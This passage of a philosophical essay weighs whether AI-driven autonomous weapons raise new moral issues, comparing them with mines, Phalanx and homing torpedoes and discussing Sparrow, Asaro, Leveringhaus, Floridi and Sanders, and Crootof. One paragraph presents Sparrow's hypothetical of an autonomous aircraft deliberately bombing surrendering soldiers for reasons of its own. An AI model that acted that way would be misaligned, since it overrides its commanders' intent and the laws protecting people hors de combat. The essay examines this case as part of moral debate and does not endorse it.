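Defenders also have to be consistent about definitions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand the rule of distinction. A narrower definition may answer some criticisms, but if it leaves out mines and interceptors, defenders can no longer cite them as autonomous weapons that people already accept.

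A modest version of the argument succeeds. Phalanx is acceptable when it shoots down a missile without a human decision, so the lack of a human decision cannot by itself make a weapon wrong. The stronger conclusion, that AI weapons raise no new moral issue, requires the third premise to hold for every column of the table.

### What critics can say about the precedents

Critics can reply that people were wrong to accept the older weapons. Bolton, Nash and Moyes, writing for the campaign group Article 36, argue that weapons triggered by their victims can rarely be used in a way that ensures distinction between civilians and combatants. They think the way an anti-personnel mine works is a moral concern in itself, in addition to the suffering it has caused. If they are right, citing the mine does not help to defend AI weapons, because the mine is objectionable too.

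This is convincing about anti-personnel mines, and most states now agree, but it is much harder to extend to every precedent. Nobody is wronged when a gun destroys an unmanned missile in flight. To reject homing torpedoes, a critic would have to hold that an airman who saw a submarine dive in 1943 could rightly attack it with a depth charge but not with a Fido homing torpedo. Some critics might accept that, but they would need a stronger reason than their dislike of machines that select targets.

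A different reply accepts the precedents but notes that those weapons were tolerated only under certain conditions. Cook argues in *Taming Killer Robots* that "meaningful human control" is useless as a standard unless its requirements are explained, and proposes assessing time, geography and discernment. Phalanx would probably do well on all three if its crew used it briefly on the open sea. A drone that hunts for lorries all night across a busy district does badly on time and geography, and its discernment depends on a recogniser that may fail in ways nobody has tested.

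This is the best reply because it explains why accepting one weapon doesn't commit anyone to accepting another. But it is an objection only to particular uses. If engineers put a well-tested learned recogniser into a ship's gun and the crew used it only far from air routes, the gun would meet the old conditions, and the reply would give no reason to treat the gun as wrong in itself.

Critics can also reply to Eason that a continuum doesn't prove its two ends are alike, since small steps can lead from a warm bath to a scalding one. Suppose an army sends out ten drones for an hour each night. Each passes five civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes 0.2% of them for targets. The army should expect 0.1 mistaken strikes a night, or one every ten nights. Now suppose it doubles the number of drones, the hours they fly, the hourly traffic they pass and the error rate. None of these changes looks like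 the start of a new kind of warfare, but together they multiply the expected mistakes by 16, to 1.6 a night.

At some point a defensible use becomes reckless, even if nobody can name the exact night. This answers Eason's challenge about whether the use is permissible. It doesn't show that the drones have changed moral category, because the same arithmetic applies to scattering more mines over busier roads.

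### Whether a perfect weapon could still be wrong

In 2019 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, asks what is repugnant about them. He warns that disgust is an unreliable guide, since people may be disgusted by harmless things and not by serious wrongs. To test the objections, he imagines a weapon that always distinguishes combatants from civilians, although he doubts that anyone will ever build one. If AI weapons are wrong in themselves, this one should be wrong too.

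The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that killing in war is permissible only if it would be fair to hold someone responsible for it. In his view, no one meets that condition when a truly autonomous machine kills, because the programmer and the commander do not control what it does, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this the most important argument against killer robots, but they reject it and defend the weapons because they think the crucial question is how fairly the weapons distribute risk.

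Sparrow's objection doesn't apply to a simple mine or torpedo, whose users know well enough what it will do. It concerns weapons that are much less like tools. In his best-known example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own, such as saving the cost of guarding prisoners. In Eason's similar example, the aircraft's sensors miss the signs of surrender. Investigators would be unable to say who was responsible in Sparrow's case, but Eason's is an ordinary recognition error, and they could ask who tested the sensors and who decided to use them there.

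In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) dismisses weapons with general intelligence as a distant prospect that armies do not want. He argues that general intelligence would be a drawback because a commander wants a weapon to have only the skills that the order requires. The Pentagon's drone contest has since shown that armed forces do want general-purpose models that can turn an order into a plan, which may include steps that nobody suggested.

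Leveringhaus replies to Sparrow that people who knowingly deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the risk they impose, which also weakens Matthias's argument. He adds that many philosophers judge a killing by whether the target had made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat, and not by whether someone can be blamed afterwards. He also points out that states can pay compensation. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians killed by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, even though he had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command.

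The point about risk is persuasive and covers most of the responsibility gap. The Bales case is weaker evidence, because there was an obvious person to blame. It shows that a government can accept a duty to pay for harm it did not order, but Sparrow wants a person to be held responsible.

Peter Asaro, another philosopher, would object even if everyone knew who was responsible. In 2012 he argued that people may not give machines the authority to start using lethal force, because taking a life is legitimate only if a human being has considered that life and the reasons for ending it. Justice in court, he argued, would likewise require people who could question whether a rule suited the case, even if a computer reached more accurate verdicts than judges and juries. If a machine recognised civilians better than soldiers did, he thought it should advise the soldiers rather than replace them.

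Applied consistently, this principle rules out much more than AI weapons, including anti-vehicle mines, whose victims nobody considers individually, and the Captor mine, which released a torpedo at crewed submarines. It doesn't rule out Phalanx when it fires at missiles, because they carry no people. Asaro acknowledged that mines, some guided missiles and automatic defences were forerunners of the weapons he wanted to ban.

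Artillery shows where the principle is unclear. A gunner who shells a trench considers the attack but not each soldier in it, and the same is true of an officer who sends a drone to attack that trench within the next ten minutes. To allow the shell but forbid the drone, the principle would have to specify how general a human decision may be, which again looks like a matter of degree.

### Reasons, respect and mercy

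*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) makes two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules for a machine to follow. This has less force against learned systems, which don't depend on anyone writing out the rules. The second is that anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't. This objection is meant to apply even if the machine always makes the right decision.

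Purves and his co-authors give an example, which Dombrovszki quotes at length, of a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion. He takes no pleasure in killing, but the harm he does means nothing to him. He likes following orders and obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality. They conclude that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be just as troubled by sending a machine.

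Most people probably are troubled, but the reason may be that a man like that might do something terrible if his orders changed. That fear is hard to put aside even though the example stipulates that he obeys the rules. Ordinary soldiers also kill out of fear, loyalty to friends or a wish to go home, and people rarely conclude that an otherwise lawful killing was wrong because the soldier had no better motive.

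A mine has no reasons for what it does. If lacking reasons is enough to condemn a weapon, the objection applies to every mine and homing torpedo. If a mine is only a tool, the reasons that matter are those of the engineer who laid it, but a defender of drones can say the same about the officer who sent one. The objection singles out AI weapons only if the machine is enough of an agent to make decisions but not enough of one to have reasons for them.

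Dombrovszki instead compares autonomous weapons with driverless cars, which may also face choices about whom to hit. A rule against machines making life-and-death choices would therefore seem to prohibit the cars as well. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because it is reasonable to demand more of a weapon built to kill, as many are, than of a car built to avoid killing anyone. Still, the rule as he reports it has no exception for machines that rarely face such choices.

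Another objection is about what enemies owe each other. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They also ask whether the usual objections apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide. They propose that autonomous weapons disrespect their targets by violating a "martial contract" between combatants. In outline, they argue that soldiers on each side give up their normal protection from being killed by other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth, but not from being killed by machines. A commander who sends a machine to kill enemy soldiers therefore does so without their permission.

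Sparrow argued in 2016 that even in war, combatants must maintain a minimal relationship of respect with the people they are trying to kill, and that this relationship is missing when a robot does the killing.

Both ideas capture something that casualty figures don't measure. But a soldier who steps on a mine, or a submariner killed by a Fido homing torpedo, also dies without anyone attending to him at that moment. If the person who laid the mine or dropped the torpedo keeps the contract, it isn't obvious why the person who launches a drone breaks it. Skerker and colleagues can reply that an autonomous weapon takes over the role of an enemy combatant, while a mine is only a tool a combatant uses, but that again depends on the machine having become an agent. It is also unclear what soldiers have agreed to. Many are conscripts who never agreed to anything, and those who volunteer today know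 that drones may hunt them.

Leveringhaus argues against these objections by separating two choices. A programmer who sends a weapon to kill enemy soldiers makes what he calls the macro-choice. The machine makes only the micro-choice of attacking one soldier rather than the two beside him. Mortar fire is similar, because nobody chooses which of the soldiers near the point of impact will die. He also does not believe that people using older weapons always appreciated the value of the lives they took. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots released bombs from 15,000 feet at coordinates they had been given and never saw who was there. He concludes that either all these forms of killing threaten human dignity or none does.

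The comparison with the mortar is strong but imperfect, because a shell strikes whoever is nearby, while a recogniser strikes one man because of how he looks. If the recogniser had learned to react to skin colour or a limp, that would be a wrong with no equivalent in the random spread of fragments. But it would be a fault in that particular weapon, which a better one could avoid.

Leveringhaus's own, more modest suggestion is that what is lost is a human soldier's ability to refuse to kill. Soldiers have often held their fire out of pity or mercy, even when they had orders and a right to shoot. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a target, it carries out its programming, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. The enemy has no right to mercy, so Leveringhaus thinks saving enough lives could outweigh its loss. He also accepts that the argument counts against some established weapons.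 A sailor with a few seconds to stop an automatic gun has almost no chance to reconsider, whereas a bomber pilot at least decides whether to press the button.

This argument applies fully to mines and most torpedoes, but less clearly to general-purpose models, because a model can refuse an order. The refusal comes from training and may not involve anything like pity. But if what matters is that an attack can still be called off at the last moment, a model that declines to bomb a crowded market offers a better chance of that than a mine can.

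Leveringhaus rejects the label "repugnant" but does not approve of the weapons. He thinks deploying them is reckless, with few exceptions, because they are unpredictable and heavily armed. An autonomous submarine, for example, might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. He also compares the weapons with landmines because they could remain active after a war. It is unclear how anyone would switch off the submarine if nobody knew where it was. Timers solve part of this problem, as they do for mines, and a small drone's battery runs flat within hours. Leveringhaus expected armies to have little interest in machines that attack people, but the Ukrainian recogniser ZIR already has a category for infantry.

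### When a machine would count as an agent

Several of these objections depend on whether an AI weapon is an agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed three tests for agency in 2004. An agent is interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings act on each other. It is autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without a direct outside cause. And it is adaptable, meaning that what happens to it can change the rules by which it changes state. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of an autonomous weapon uses much the same vocabulary.

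| Machine | Interactivity | Autonomy | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Barely | Only if it has a clock | No |
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone with a fixed learned recogniser | Yes | Yes | No |
| General-purpose model with tools | Yes | Yes | Depends on how closely one looks |

A plain pressure mine only reacts to weight. If it has a timer that deactivates it after 30 days without anything touching it, it passes the test of autonomy. Phalanx keeps searching and revising its estimates between radar echoes. It corrects its aim during a burst, but by a method that never changes. The drone's recogniser is adaptable while engineers are training it. Once they fix its parameters, it applies the same learned rule throughout the flight, unless they let it keep learning in the field.

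Floridi and Sanders recognised that whether a machine counts as changing its own rules depends on the level of detail at which someone describes it. A sea mine with a ship counter lets three ships pass and sinks the fourth. An observer on shore might suppose that it had learned from the first three, but anyone who opened the case would find a counter following one fixed rule. A general-purpose model is a harder case. Its weights stay fixed while it directs the drones at the bridge, but if the commander types at midnight that ambulances may cross, the model will probably treat every later ambulance differently. Someone who sees only the orders and the strikes would conclude that its rules had changed, while someone who examines the weights would find no change.

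The tests are a sensible way to sort machines, but passing them has little moral significance. A thermostat that learns when a family gets up passes all three, and nobody would blame it for a cold bedroom. Floridi and Sanders called something a moral agent if its actions could cause good or evil, but they held that it could be accountable for a harm, as its source, without being responsible in the sense that involves blame. On their account, people could correct, disconnect or delete an artificial agent that did harm. Armies already do this with faulty missiles, so calling a weapon a moral agent in this sense doesn't change what they may do with it or what its users owe the victims.

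Blame makes sense only for something that can understand a reason not to kill, act on that reason, and answer for ignoring it. A mine, Phalanx and a recogniser plainly do none of this. A general-purpose model can produce a fluent explanation of why an attack would be wrong, and it may refuse to carry it out. Philosophers disagree about whether that could ever amount to understanding, and many who doubt it think a moral agent must be conscious. The refusal alone doesn't settle the question, because engineers can train a model to refuse or comply without giving it any new reason.

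Another, practical reason to be slow to call the machine an agent is that a commander whose drones have killed a family would find it convenient to blame the model. Calling it an agent wouldn't excuse him, though. Officers answer for what they order human subordinates to do, and they can be at fault for failing to supervise them. The commander would still have chosen the model, its tools and its limits.

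### Neither weapon nor soldier

Crootof thinks that having to choose between "weapon" and "combatant" is part of the problem. The law judges a weapon by whether its design allows any lawful use, but it judges combatants by their conduct, and relies on training and punishment to improve that conduct. An autonomous weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful as a weapon, because a commander can send it somewhere with no civilians, but it would fail as a combatant, because combatants must draw the distinction themselves.

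Crootof shows that both sides in the debate take advantage of this. Supporters of a ban treat the machine as a soldier when they object that it can't show mercy or face trial, but as a weapon when they want to ban it. Opponents call it a weapon when they argue that people can use it lawfully, then compare it to a soldier who never gets tired or vengeful. Crootof admits she has switched between the two herself. Switching can be justified. A self-driving truck might reasonably count as a vehicle under a speed limit and as a driver when a court decides who is liable for a crash. But each switch needs a reason, and people in this debate often don't give one.

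Her objections to the comparison with soldiers are convincing. Military training assumes that recruits arrive with common sense and a basic morality, which nobody can assume of software. Punishment can't deter a machine. She also considers child soldiers, who can act unpredictably and may be too young to be guilty of a war crime. The law leaves no gap in responsibility there, because the commander is liable for the crime of recruiting the child. But that rule exists to protect children from war, a reason that doesn't apply to machines.

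Animals are the closest match, in her view. A war dog acts independently but can't learn the law of war or commit a crime, so handlers train it heavily and use it for limited purposes. Medieval courts sometimes tried animals, and they condemned more than one pig to death for killing an infant. Modern law has abandoned such trials and has almost no rules on animals as combatants, so the comparison offers little to copy. But it helps correct the idea that a machine must be either a tool or a responsible agent, because a dog is neither, and people have used dogs in war without inventing a new moral status for them.

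Crootof finds the comparison with weapons the hardest to dismiss, and she accepts that existing weapons law will govern most uses of today's systems. She argues that this law has three main gaps: it has no agreed way to review a machine that acts independently or learns, it doesn't settle how much human involvement an attack requires, and it leaves no one criminally liable for some deaths. International criminal law generally requires intent or recklessness, so if a carefully tested weapon unexpectedly destroys a hospital, the law treats this as an accident and the victims bear the loss.

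She also worries that comparisons limit what people can imagine. The phrase "driverless car" makes people picture a car with an empty driver's seat, when the real change might be a road network that runs all its vehicles together. Lawyers who picture a single robot may similarly overlook a system of sensors, drones and software that could wage war in a new way, even though each part would pass a weapon review. The Pentagon's plans for fleets under a general-purpose model make this warning more relevant than it was in 2018.

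Such systems may still belong to the moral category of weapons. Weapons law also had no rules on timers or metal detectors until the mine protocols added them, and mines remained weapons throughout. A gap in the law shows that its drafters hadn't foreseen a problem. Crootof calls autonomous weapons "fundamentally distinct", but the reforms she proposes don't depend on that claim. They include standards for testing and review, and strict liability, under which a state would have to pay for the harm its autonomous weapons cause even if nobody was at fault. A government could accept that duty without deciding whether the machine was a weapon or an agent, and it would owe the family of someone killed by mistake the same compensation either way.
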